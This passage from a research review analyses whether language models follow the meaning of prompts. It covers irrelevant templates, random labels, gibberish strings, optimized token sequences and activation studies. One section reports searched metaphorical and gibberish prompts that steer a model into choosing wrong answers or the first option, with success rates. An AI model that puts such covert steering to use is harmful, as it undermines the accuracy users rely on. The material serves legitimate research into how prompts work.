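The models had between 235 million and 175 billion weights. In most tests they had between 4 and 256 solved examples, as training data or, for GPT-3, in the prompt. With these examples, irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones on every model. Misleading templates did worse on only some models, and empty ones usually did much worse. For GPT-3, only the empty templates were clearly worse than the instructive ones.

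Solved examples show a model the task whatever the template asks for, so tests without examples are better evidence of the template's effect. In those tests, only the T0 family of instruction-tuned models scored well above chance. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, the version with the most training, did better on average with instructive templates than with any other kind, as the message view predicts.

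T0++ scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% with a template expressing relief that Middle English had lost most of its inflections.

The answer words mattered more than the template. With 32 examples and a good instruction, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small masked language model, was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant that. A misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers often beat a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". This fits the evidence view fairly well, because two related sentences and a yes-or-no answer already suggest what kind of question connects them. The scoring may also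 have helped the bad templates, because Webson and Pavlick compared only the probabilities of the permitted answer words, so a template could not fail by leading the model to write something else.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave such instructions to people. The participants ignored the irrelevant ones and, like models, did well on the underlying task. Success with an irrelevant prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand prompts. When the instructions were misleading, however, people followed them and models did not. The misleading grammar question is thus a stronger challenge to the message view than the irrelevant remark about Middle English.

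### Examples with the wrong answers

Researchers can also change the content of worked examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 solved examples, replacing the correct answers with random ones from the same set of labels. They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used each model in two ways, to predict the label from the input or the input from the label.

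Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the examples usually kept most of their benefit. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was an exception and lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes did more harm. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs in the examples with sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels from inputs. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, the model did about as well as with no examples, or worse. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the inputs, the labels and the layout looked like. Reynolds and McDonell had argued that examples locate a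 task the model has already learned, and Min and colleagues cite this argument as consistent with their results.

Some effects were much larger than these averages suggest. On a set of financial news phrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reanalyzed the experiments and concluded that models' sensitivity to labels varied across settings. The effect also depends on whether labels are random or reversed. Random labels contain no pattern, so they do little to override what a model learned in training. If every positive review is labelled "negative", the labels form a clear pattern that contradicts the training text.

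*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that larger models are better at following reversed labels in a prompt's examples. A model that followed them perfectly would get every test question wrong when scored against the correct labels. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to about chance, so the reversed examples cancelled their usual associations without replacing them. Some larger models scored well below chance.

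*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened this ability and that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. Whether a model uses the specific content of its examples depends on its size and training, so the first results with random labels do not hold for all language models.

A later claim about small models, in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), is less informative than it appears. The study gave small models film reviews with reversed labels and emphasizes that no prediction matched both the true label and the reversed one. Those two labels always differ, so this figure would be zero for any model. About half of the predictions matched the reversed labels, which is what guessing would produce on a two-label task.

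### Random strings

A random string can't mislead a model about the task, because it has no readable content. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, put random tokens between a text and its label, where a person might write "Answer:". They drew 160 strings, kept the one that worked best on 64 training cases and tested it on new cases. The average results on nine classification tasks were:

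| Model | "Answer:" | Random string, no selection | Best of 160 random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3% | 45.1% | 61.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 60.8% | 75.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 76.3% | 81.9% |

An unselected random string did worse than "Answer:" on every model. The benefit came from trying 160 strings and keeping the best, while "Answer:" was the only human-written string tested. Selection helped the base models in the table much more than the instruction-tuned ones. Every prompt also included a solved example, which showed the task even when the string between text and label was nonsense.

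Lu and colleagues say that a random string has a better than 40% chance of beating the human-written one. That figure comes from one set of news stories and four models, and it includes strings that a language model wrote. For tokens drawn purely at random, the chance ranged from 21% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 71% on GPT-2 XL. "Answer:" was an especially weak choice for GPT-2 XL on this task, scoring 46.5% while unselected random strings averaged 57.0%.

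The best strings seldom worked on other tasks. On GPT-2 XL, the best string for sorting news scored 79.7% on that task but only 50.0% on one set of film reviews, about what guessing would give. This would be hard to explain by anything in the string related to news. The string may instead correct a bias towards certain labels, and that bias would differ from task to task.

In another test, on school arithmetic problems, a Mistral model averaged 37.8% with random strings, 38.3% with a request to think step by step, and 47.3% with the best random string. The best string's lead could be due to luck. The scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each came from 64 problems. If 160 equally good strings each had an independent 38% chance on every problem, the best would be expected to score over 50%. The strings were tested on the same problems, so their scores would vary less than this,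 but a lead of about nine points is still not surprising. The near tie between the step-by-step request and the average random string is more interesting, but the prompts also contained five worked solutions, which may have made the request redundant.

### A search for prompts about something else

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for readable prompts that seem to have nothing to do with the task. Their search treats the model as a black box and uses only its answers, unlike the gradient searches described earlier:

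1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 system prompts. Its instructions forbid any mention of the task's subject or of ways to solve it, and encourage strange settings such as rituals, night watches and sealed archives.
2. A filter rejects any prompt with a banned word. For arithmetic, the list includes "number", "calculate" and "equation".
3. The target model answers a set of training questions with each remaining prompt in place.
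4. The generator rewrites the five best prompts into 24 new ones. The search does this three times, using mostly new questions each time.
5. The best candidates compete on a validation set, and the winner goes on to the test questions.

In one prompt for school arithmetic, the model plays an archivist who feeds a question into a fire until only one symbol survives. The model must not describe the smoke, must keep its words "minimal and heavy", and must end with "Final answer:" and the surviving shape.

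Batorski and colleagues tested four models on seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. They compared the results with seven general prompts, such as a request to think step by step, and with PromptWizard, an optimizer that knows the task. They also searched for a "universal" prompt for each model, to use on all seven benchmarks. The averages were:

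| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts | Universal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

Picking the best general prompt after seeing the scores slightly inflates the results in that column. Even so, the unrelated prompts came close to the best alternative on the three smaller models and beat it by 5 points on the largest. If those prompts really had nothing to do with the tasks, this would be strong evidence against the message view.

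However, many of them describe the task in other words. The smallest model's prompt for murder mysteries describes four catalog cards in a drawer and tells the model to file the one that matches. In a prompt for GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, four tiles fall into a tray and only one fits the empty slot. Both prompts tell the model to choose one of several options and give its letter. The filter could not catch this because it checked only for banned words.

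Batorski and colleagues argue that the prompts are unrelated to the tasks because their embeddings are no closer to those of the task descriptions than the embeddings of random texts are. Embedding similarity may mostly reflect a text's subject, though. A story about tiles and a science exam have different subjects, but they can share the structure of choosing one item from four.

The universal prompt for the largest model has no story. It is an ordinary formatting instruction to remove introductions, explanations and conversation, and to give only the option label or the value. It did as well as the seven separate prompts.

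### Does answer length explain the gain?

The baseline scores for the largest model are suspiciously low. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored 33% with the step-by-step request and 18% when asked to recall similar problems first. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the same set of 85.4% for Gemma 3 27B and 82.6% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two older models of similar size.

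A likely reason is that Batorski and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Careful solutions to competition problems are often longer, and a model cut off before its final answer will probably get no credit. A prompt that asks for a short answer would avoid this problem. The unrelated prompts scored 46% on MATH500 and the universal prompt 51%, much better than the baselines but still far below what such a model should score.

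This would also explain why the unrelated prompts brought no gain on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that need little working. The largest model scored about 96% on it with either the step-by-step request or the unrelated prompt. Batorski and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could do so by raising the limit or by also comparing a prompt that plainly asks for a short answer.

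Their gibberish experiment points the same way. They had the generator write prompts made mostly of meaningless strings such as "b9#yk-w3", and tested them on GPQA:

| Model | Best general prompt | Readable unrelated prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

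On the largest model, gibberish prompts did as well as readable ones. The scores suggest a test set of 90 questions, so the gap between 54.4% and 55.2% is less than one question. But the gibberish prompts kept some English. One includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more", and ends by asking for only the option letter. These fragments are what it most clearly shares with the readable prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the model did not need the story, but the model may still have used the instructions that remained.

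Format can't be the whole explanation. Batorski and colleagues tested parts of the prompt about catalog cards and found that the format line alone left the smallest model near chance on the murder mysteries. Adding the role, the tone of voice and the instruction to file one card raised accuracy substantially, and adding the list of prohibitions last produced the largest gain. Each part's contribution is uncertain, because the test used one small model and, judging by the scores, only 50 questions.

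Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions about prompts before because of how they scored answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 wordings of the same requests. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings when scoring used the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. Human judges largely agreed with the model judge.

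Hua and colleagues show that a large difference between prompts can come from the way answers are counted. Some real sensitivity remained, because on about a quarter of the questions that people checked, the answer was right with some paraphrases and wrong with others. The study tested only paraphrases, so it doesn't show that irrelevant prompts work equally well.

Answer format may also partly explain why prompts transfer poorly between tasks. On OLMo 3 7B, unrelated prompts scored 89.7% on school arithmetic when the search had used arithmetic questions, but 14.2% when it had used medical ones. The medical questions were multiple choice, so those prompts probably included an instruction to answer with a letter, while the arithmetic problems required a number. Prompts found using the mathematics competition problems, which also need a written-out answer, scored 84.8% on school arithmetic.

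### Can unrelated text replace a plain instruction?

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make a model choose the first option, answer wrongly or give a certain kind of number. They compared each with a single plain command, such as "Always pick a prime number". The percentages show how often Qwen3.5-27B did what the researchers wanted:

| Goal | Plain instruction | Unrelated text |
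|---|---|---|
| First option, GPQA | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Wrong answer, GPQA | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answer, OpenBookQA | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Even number, school arithmetic | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Prime number, school arithmetic | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| Number below 10, school arithmetic | 78.0% | 18.3% |

The plain command was far better at producing primes and small numbers. The unrelated prompts may hardly have affected the primes. Their success rates for primes were between 14.4% and 15.4% on all four models, although the models differ greatly in ability. We would expect this if about 15% of the answers were prime without steering, but Batorski and colleagues give no rate for unsteered answers, so we can't check.

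Some of the unrelated prompts worked. Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 96% of the OpenBookQA questions right, but one of these prompts made it get 81% wrong. However, the example prompts convey the goal through a metaphor. One prompt for wrong answers is about weaving. It calls the thread that fits the pattern a trap and tells the model to choose the one that feels like a mistake. Another, meant to make the model pick the first option, describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. The generator's instructions suggested phrases like "discard all alternatives that follow". A person could work out what these prompts ask for, so their success favors the message view.

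On some small models, the unrelated metaphor worked much better than the command. Llama 3.2 1B chose the first option on OpenBookQA 35.2% of the time when told to and 81.5% of the time when given the metaphor. The comparison is unequal because the search tried up to 96 candidates, while the researchers wrote only one command. A search among differently worded commands might have found a better one.

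Gibberish was much worse at this. On GPQA it made the largest model choose the first option 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for readable unrelated text. It also did worse than the plain command on every model except the smallest. Batorski and colleagues conclude that steering a model to one specific output requires a coherent text. The message view easily explains this, because the gibberish kept the request for a single letter but lost the words that indicate which letter.

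### Meaningless tokens that help with reasoning

Shi and colleagues inserted a row of identical slashes between the system prompt and a mathematics question. On six models, this raised average scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on a small set of harder competition problems. A row of slashes contains no instruction or metaphor, so an effect would be good evidence for the control view.

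Shi and colleagues argue that the slashes take a small share of the first layer's attention away from the real words, as a trained prefix does. All the slashes have nearly the same value vector, so together they push the output in one direction. They think this shift leaves fewer activations close to zero in the first feed-forward layer. Digits, operators and conjunctions matter for reasoning and have the most activations near zero, so strengthening those activations could help the model reason.

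To test this, they removed the slashes and instead moved some of the near-zero activations away from zero. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0% on MATH500 with neither slashes nor the edit, 44.9% with slashes and 45.8% with the edit. For a Qwen mathematics model, the figures were 72.4%, 75.0% and 73.4%. So editing activations without adding tokens can bring a similar gain, though that doesn't prove that the slashes work the same way.

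Repeating the word "he" 55 times also helped, but random sentences hurt performance. By this account, repetition helps because each copy adds the same small push, while a sentence adds varied content that interferes with the question.

The effect is fragile, however. Slashes at the start of the prompt lowered the Qwen model's score to 69.6%, and slashes at random positions lowered it to 51.2%. Slashes at the end cut it to zero because the model repeated them instead of answering. Using question marks instead of slashes also lowered the score to 69.6%. Shi and colleagues chose the best-performing lengths in at least some of these tests, which would favor the slashes just as picking the best of 160 strings favored random text.

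The gains are also smaller than the unexplained variation in the baselines. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH500 without slashes is 41.8%, 43.0% or 35.4% in different parts of the paper. On the harder problems, slashes raised its score from 7.9% to 9.9% in one comparison and lowered it from 11.1% to 7.8% in another. It is therefore uncertain whether slashes help in general, even if the account of how they affect attention is right.

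Zur and colleagues (2025) describe another way a token could have an effect unrelated to its meaning. In token entanglement, as they call it, a number in the prompt raises the probability of an unrelated word, such as the name of an animal. They propose that this happens because a network cannot set each token's probability separately. Its last layer computes the scores for the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, from one vector of a few thousand numbers, so a change that makes one token more probable tends to raise some others as well. If mentioning a number makes the model more likely to produce that number, an entangled word can become more likely too. Zur and colleagues wanted to explain the "subliminal learning" experiments of Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in which number sequences written by a model carried traces of its favorite animal. Token entanglement would clearly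 support the control view, unless the number and the word simply occur together in the training text.

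## Which parts of a gibberish prompt do the work?

The gibberish prompts that Batorski and colleagues tested on science questions still contained some plain English, which may have produced most of the effect. Researchers can check this by deleting, replacing or moving tokens in a string that works and seeing whether the output changes. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2025) ran many such tests in *Evil twins are not that evil*, mainly on 208 strings for Pythia-6.9B, a base model, with repeats on five other models.

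Rakotonirina and colleagues had the model continue passages from Wikipedia, about 39 tokens long on average, by always choosing the most probable token. They dropped cases where the result resembled the real continuation, which the model might have memorized. They then used a version of greedy coordinate gradient to look for ten tokens that would lead the model to the same continuation, running up to 50 rounds with 256 candidates in each. They kept a string only if the model produced exactly the same continuation, which averaged about eight tokens.

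This goal is narrower than that of Melamed and colleagues, whose twins had to match a range of answers. One of the strings includes "autoimmune", "antibodies" and the fragment "arth" among stray punctuation, and ends with "they". The model continues it with "attack the body's own tissues."

### Tokens that can be deleted

The first test removed tokens one at a time, keeping each deletion that left the continuation unchanged, until any further deletion would change it. This shortened 73% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all the tokens were unnecessary.

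These leftover tokens probably come from the fixed length, since the search has to fill ten positions even if eight would be enough. When Rakotonirina and colleagues allowed more than ten tokens, they mostly got additional useless tokens, and with fewer than ten the search usually failed.

Digits, punctuation, bits of code and foreign characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained. Some of the strange-looking tokens in gibberish therefore have no effect on the output and support none of the three views, but others could not be deleted without changing it.

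### The last token

Deletion almost never removed the last token, and replacing that token nearly always changed the continuation completely. This is partly because the network predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, where the last token enters. The exact-match rule also makes the last token more important, because a continuation with the wrong first word fails regardless of what follows.

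The last token also fits naturally with what comes after it. Rakotonirina and colleagues counted how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in the Pile, Pythia's training text. Most pairs inside the gibberish never occur there, but the pair formed by the string's last token and the continuation's first token is typically about as common as a pair in ordinary text. One string that leads to a line from a film review contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark. The Wikipedia passage it replaces also ends with an opening quotation mark, after the names of a reviewer and a magazine.

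This favors the evidence view. The search could put any token last, and its loss did not reward natural wording. If the strings worked only by exploiting quirks of the network, there would be no reason to expect the last token to be one that often comes before the next word in the training text.

Older strings show something similar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) lists several that AutoPrompt, a search method by Shin and colleagues, found for BERT. The string for a person's profession puts "supporters studied politicians musician turned" between the name and the blank. BERT's top answer was right 15.8% of the time with this string and 0.7% with a hand-written sentence ending in "by profession". The string for a person's native language ends with "speaks proper", which leads naturally to the name of a language.

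BERT uses the text on both sides of a blank, so it does not have to predict from the final position. Even so, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues found in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) that deleting the last token of BERT's five-token strings sharply reduced their accuracy. A token's position next to the answer therefore seems to matter in itself. Strings found with T5-Large depended less on any single token.

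### Fillers and keywords

Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each token in the shortened strings, one at a time, with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation exactly the same. The average number of such substitutes was 303 but the median was only 15, so a minority of tokens accounts for most of the total. Symbols and digits had more substitutes (a median of about 74) than words and pieces of words (a median of 9).

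Rakotonirina and colleagues call the flexible tokens fillers. A filler can't be deleted, but many unrelated tokens can replace it. The most common substitutes are numbers, pieces of words and parts of names, such as "Moore" or "Green". They suspect that a number can work as a filler when the continuation depends on the presence of a quantity or date but not on which one it is. Similarly, one common surname may work as well as another.

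Keywords have few substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Other substitutes were only loosely related, such as "then" for "before" or "leaving" for "forming".

Even a "filler" token can be replaced by only a small share of other tokens. One with 100 harmless substitutes still fails with 99% of the 10,000 candidates. Melamed and colleagues tried only one replacement, a placeholder, which may explain why they found so few irrelevant tokens in their twins.

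However, the test is also strict about what counts as harmless. It measures larger changes with BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and classes anything below 0.2 as a strong effect. One continuation changed from "in a suicide bombing in Iraq" to "in Iraq", and another from "skills to protect herself and others" to "skills to protect the user from harm". Both count as strong effects, although the general idea remained. The figures may therefore understate how many substitutions are harmless for a user who doesn't care about exact wording.

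Keywords fit both the message view and the evidence view. The looser substitutes fit the evidence view better, because "leaving" does not mean the same as "forming" but could still suggest the same kind of text. The control view could also explain these substitutes, since related words have similar embeddings and so produce similar internal states. Fillers support the control view best, because their effect depends so little on their content. But a filler that indicates "some number" or "some surname" would still be evidence, though weak, about what follows, and the experiment does not show how many fillers work this way.

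### One string taken apart

The string "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" makes Pythia write about selling a painting. It has only seven words, so the first test had presumably already removed its dispensable tokens. Two single replacements changed the continuation as follows:

| Change to the string | Continuation |
|---|---|
| None | to sell it to pay off her debts. |
| "Anne" becomes "Im" | to sell it to a wealthy collector. |
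| "creditors" becomes "()" | to take a break from her work and go for a walk. |

The last token, "decides", is followed by "to" and a verb in all three cases, as it often is in ordinary English. "Creditors" behaves like a keyword, since the debts and the sale both disappear without it. "Anne" appears to be the source of "her", which remains when "creditors" is removed and disappears when "Anne" is removed. But the parts do not work independently, because removing "Anne" also removes the debts, even though "creditors" is still in the prompt.

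Neither replacement reveals a filler, but "Several" is probably one in the prompt "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively", which Pythia continues with ", as if they were a single bird." Changing "Several" to the unrelated word "Accordingly" made no difference. Changing "feather" to "bands" changed the bird in the continuation to a band.

In another string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Rakotonirina and colleagues take such cases as signs of composition, meaning that a string's effect depends partly on what its parts mean. This would support the message view, though a model could also produce "Canada" from "Toronto" by association alone.

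To see how general the pattern was, they looked at cases where replacing a token in the prompt changed a word in the continuation. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, and the original token was in 48%. Both figures should be around 50% if there were no relation, so the tendency is weak and the neat examples are not typical.

### Can people tell which tokens matter?

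The four team members also labelled 1,971 tokens as important or unimportant by intuition. The tokens they judged important had a median of 2 harmless substitutes. For the others, the paper gives a median of 15 in one place and 35 in another. The second figure is more plausible, because 15 is also the median for all tokens together. Among words and word pieces alone, the medians were 2 and 23, so the team was not just separating words from symbols.

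So the strings are less opaque than they look, but the labels don't test whether people can predict what gibberish will do, because the labellers saw the continuation and could pick out the words related to it. They were also the researchers who designed the study. On a sample that all four labelled, they agreed unanimously about 63% of the time.

Wang and colleagues, whose method evolves prompts by deleting tokens from worked examples, were more pessimistic. They found that neither human intuition about word meanings nor several automatic importance scores could reliably guide the deletions. Their problem was harder because they needed to know in advance which deletions would improve accuracy on new cases, whereas the labellers were explaining a single output they had already seen.

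### Ordinary text can lose even more

If deletion and replacement affected only gibberish in these ways, gibberish might involve a special mechanism. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. These are the results for deletion:

| Model | Gibberish strings shortened | Tokens removed (of 10) | Passages shortened | Tokens removed (of about 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
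| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 1.2 | 99% | 21.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73% | 1.9 | over 99% | 23.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 2.9 | 100% | 23.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 1.2 | 100% | 23.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 1.2 | 100% | 24.0 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 0.4 | 92% | 21.4 |

On Pythia-6.9B, 61% of the tokens in an ordinary passage could be deleted without changing the continuation. Some deletions removed only modifiers, but many left a telegraphic list of words that looked rather like gibberish. In 95% of the passages, the deleted tokens included some of the last ten, so the deletions were not limited to the distant beginning. The last token was even harder to delete than it was in the gibberish prompts. In the replacement test, some tokens were again keywords, with a few related substitutes, and others were fillers, with many unrelated ones.

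After deletion, a passage had about 15 tokens left and a gibberish string about 8. The strings produce the same continuation with about half as many tokens, probably because the search was limited to ten positions. This fits the earlier finding by Melamed and colleagues that damaging a single token usually changed the effect of a twin more than it changed the effect of an ordinary prompt.

The results differed for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model of the six. Almost no tokens could be removed from its gibberish strings, although more than half could still be removed from its ordinary passages. With one such model and 104 strings, it is hard to say whether instruction tuning caused the difference. The largest model tested has 12 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

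Which words a prompt can lose probably depends on the task. Function words like "the" and "of" were among the most typical deletions from the Wikipedia passages, but *DiffuMask* (2026) reports a different pattern in prompts for sorting questions and reviews and for solving arithmetic problems. In a small sample, the deleted tokens contained nearly the same mix of parts of speech as the full prompts, with slight differences such as more punctuation and fewer verbs on one dataset.

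### How much does order matter?

The order of the tokens before the last one also matters in a gibberish string. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled those tokens and left the last one in place, the new continuations had an average BLEU score of only 0.06 against the originals, compared with 0.03 when the last token moved too. They had expected the first shuffle to do little harm, which would be the case if the string were just a set of keywords followed by a well-chosen last token, as the tests so far suggest.

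One possible reason is that shuffling breaks up words, because many tokens are only pieces of words. Short sequences inside the string may also matter. When a neighboring pair of tokens from a string occurred in the Pile in at least one order, the string's own order was the more common one in 60.5% of cases, only modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

Like the gibberish prompts, the shortened Wikipedia passages were sensitive to token order. Their BLEU score was 0.02 when shuffled, or 0.03 with the last token kept in place. Scores this low show that the exact continuation was lost, but the shuffled passages could still have led to text on the same subject.

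Ishibashi and colleagues had earlier concluded that AutoPrompt's strings depend more on word order than hand-written prompts do. They tested RoBERTa-large on whether one sentence follows from another, using four ten-token strings for each of two datasets. On the first dataset, shuffling the strings lowered their average accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%. Deleting seven of the ten tokens at random lowered it about as much, to 54.8%. Shuffling the hand-written prompt lowered its accuracy only from 95.1% to 92.7%.

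This comparison is unfair. The hand-written prompt was only a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma placed around the two sentences, so it had no words to reorder. Ishibashi and colleagues also trained all of the model's weights to use it, whereas AutoPrompt left the model frozen. With all three marks deleted, the trained model still scored 94.6%. On the second dataset, AutoPrompt's strings scored 37.7% before any shuffling, not much better than guessing among three labels, so shuffling could not lower their accuracy much. The experiment shows that order mattered for strings that worked, but not that it matters more for them than for ordinary sentences.

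*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* also reports that shuffling AutoPrompt's strings always greatly reduced accuracy. Strings found using BERT and T5-Large together transferred better between models and were less sensitive to order than those found using BERT alone. Word associations that many models share could explain both results, but the simpler explanation may be that T5-Large is itself unusually insensitive to shuffling.

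The order of tokens in a gibberish prompt can matter even when the prompt contains nothing like a sentence. Most neighboring pairs of tokens never occur in the training text, and the strings contain no clause a reader could parse. Grammar is visible mainly where the last token meets the continuation, as with "decides" and "to sell". Much of the rest of the effect seems to come from associations between recognizable words, such as "creditors" and "debts". A simple message view, on which the model works out what a sentence says, cannot explain this, but a looser version, on which the model uses the meanings of individual words, can explain it about as well as the evidence view does.

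## Does a model process gibberish the way it processes language?

Deleting and replacing tokens shows which parts of a prompt affect the output, but a network could produce the same output in more than one way. If gibberish worked through parts of the network that ordinary language hardly uses, that would support the control view. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared a network's internal activity on readable and optimized prompts for the same facts, and concluded that the network processes gibberish through different pathways.

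### Three kinds of prompt for the same facts

They tested two OPT models, base models from Meta with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. Each task covered one kind of fact, such as which continent a place is on, and the model received the name of a place followed by a prompt. The human prompts were paraphrases like "belongs to the continent of". AutoPrompt, the gradient search of Shin and colleagues, supplied strings of five tokens, such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". A third method trained soft prompts of five vectors. On the larger model, the averages over 24 tasks were:

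| | Human prompts | Searched tokens | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | about 400 | about 30,000 | not measured |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so the optimized prompts made predictions more concentrated as well as more accurate.

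Some of the gain in accuracy may come from getting the model to answer in the expected format. The two optimization methods learned from 1,000 example facts per task, and an answer counted as correct only if it was the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary. After "belongs to the continent of", a model might well rank "the" first. A search would favor strings that prevent this, and preventing it would also lower the entropy.

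### Why do improbable prompts work so well?

Perplexity turns the probabilities of a prompt's n tokens into a single number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 400 means that the model gave each token a probability of about 1 in 400, on geometric average. OPT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,265. The mean for the searched prompts was fairly close to that, although a few extreme prompts probably raised it, since the top 2.5% had perplexities above 900,000. The smaller model's results were less scattered, and the gap was about as wide, with means of about 600 for human prompts and 41,000 for searched ones.

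This seems to contradict an earlier result. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a prompt works better when the model is more familiar with its wording, and used low perplexity as a sign of familiarity. The researchers wrote a few prompts for each task, used a language model and machine translation to produce about 100 paraphrases, and tested them on three sizes of OPT and on Bloom, a multilingual model.

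Wording made a large difference. On a set of news stories, the largest OPT model scored 40.9% when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when asked for the most accurate label. Prompts with lower perplexity did much better on this task, with a correlation of −0.77 between perplexity and accuracy across all the prompts. The correlations were weaker on the other six classification tasks, ranging from −0.51 to 0.18. For translating single words into nine languages, the correlations between perplexity and the probability of the right answer were between −0.44 and −0.48. Putting the words in quotation marks lowered perplexity and improved performance. Quotation marks had also helped Reynolds and McDonell get translations from GPT-3.

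The rule is unreliable even for readable prompts. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one feature at a time, such as tense or a single word. They found no general relation between perplexity and accuracy across five models and six datasets. One instruction-tuned model with 30 billion weights classified 96.1% of film reviews correctly when the questions were in the past tense ("Did you find...") and 89.9% when they were in the present tense, although present-tense instructions are presumably more common.

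The results of Gonen and colleagues and Kervadec and colleagues are compatible because they concern different sets of prompts. Gonen and colleagues studied only fluent prompts that described the task, and warned that their finding might not hold for arbitrary strings. When all the prompts describe roughly the same task, their familiarity to the model can determine which works best. AutoPrompt directly raises the probability of the right answers, regardless of how probable the prompt itself is. Perplexity measures only how expected a prompt is, so a string found by AutoPrompt can have very high perplexity and still strongly shift the model's prediction toward the right answer.

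### Do gibberish and sentences activate the same units?

To see whether the prompts also worked differently inside the network, Kervadec and colleagues examined units in the feed-forward layers, where models may store factual knowledge. Each unit computes one number. The team counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects in the task (the places, in the continent example). For two prompts on the same task, they then computed:

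overlap = units active for both prompts ÷ units active for at least one of them

If one prompt activates units 1 to 4 and another activates units 3 to 8, they share two units out of eight, so the overlap is 25%. Across both models, the average overlap was 33% to 66% for prompts of the same type and 13% to 26% for prompts of different types.

Similar activations were also a much weaker sign of similar answers when the two prompts were of different types. On the larger model, the correlation between activation overlap and answer agreement was 0.60 for pairs of human prompts, but 0.13 when a human prompt was paired with a searched string. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have accidentally developed a "distinct pathway" for unnatural language.

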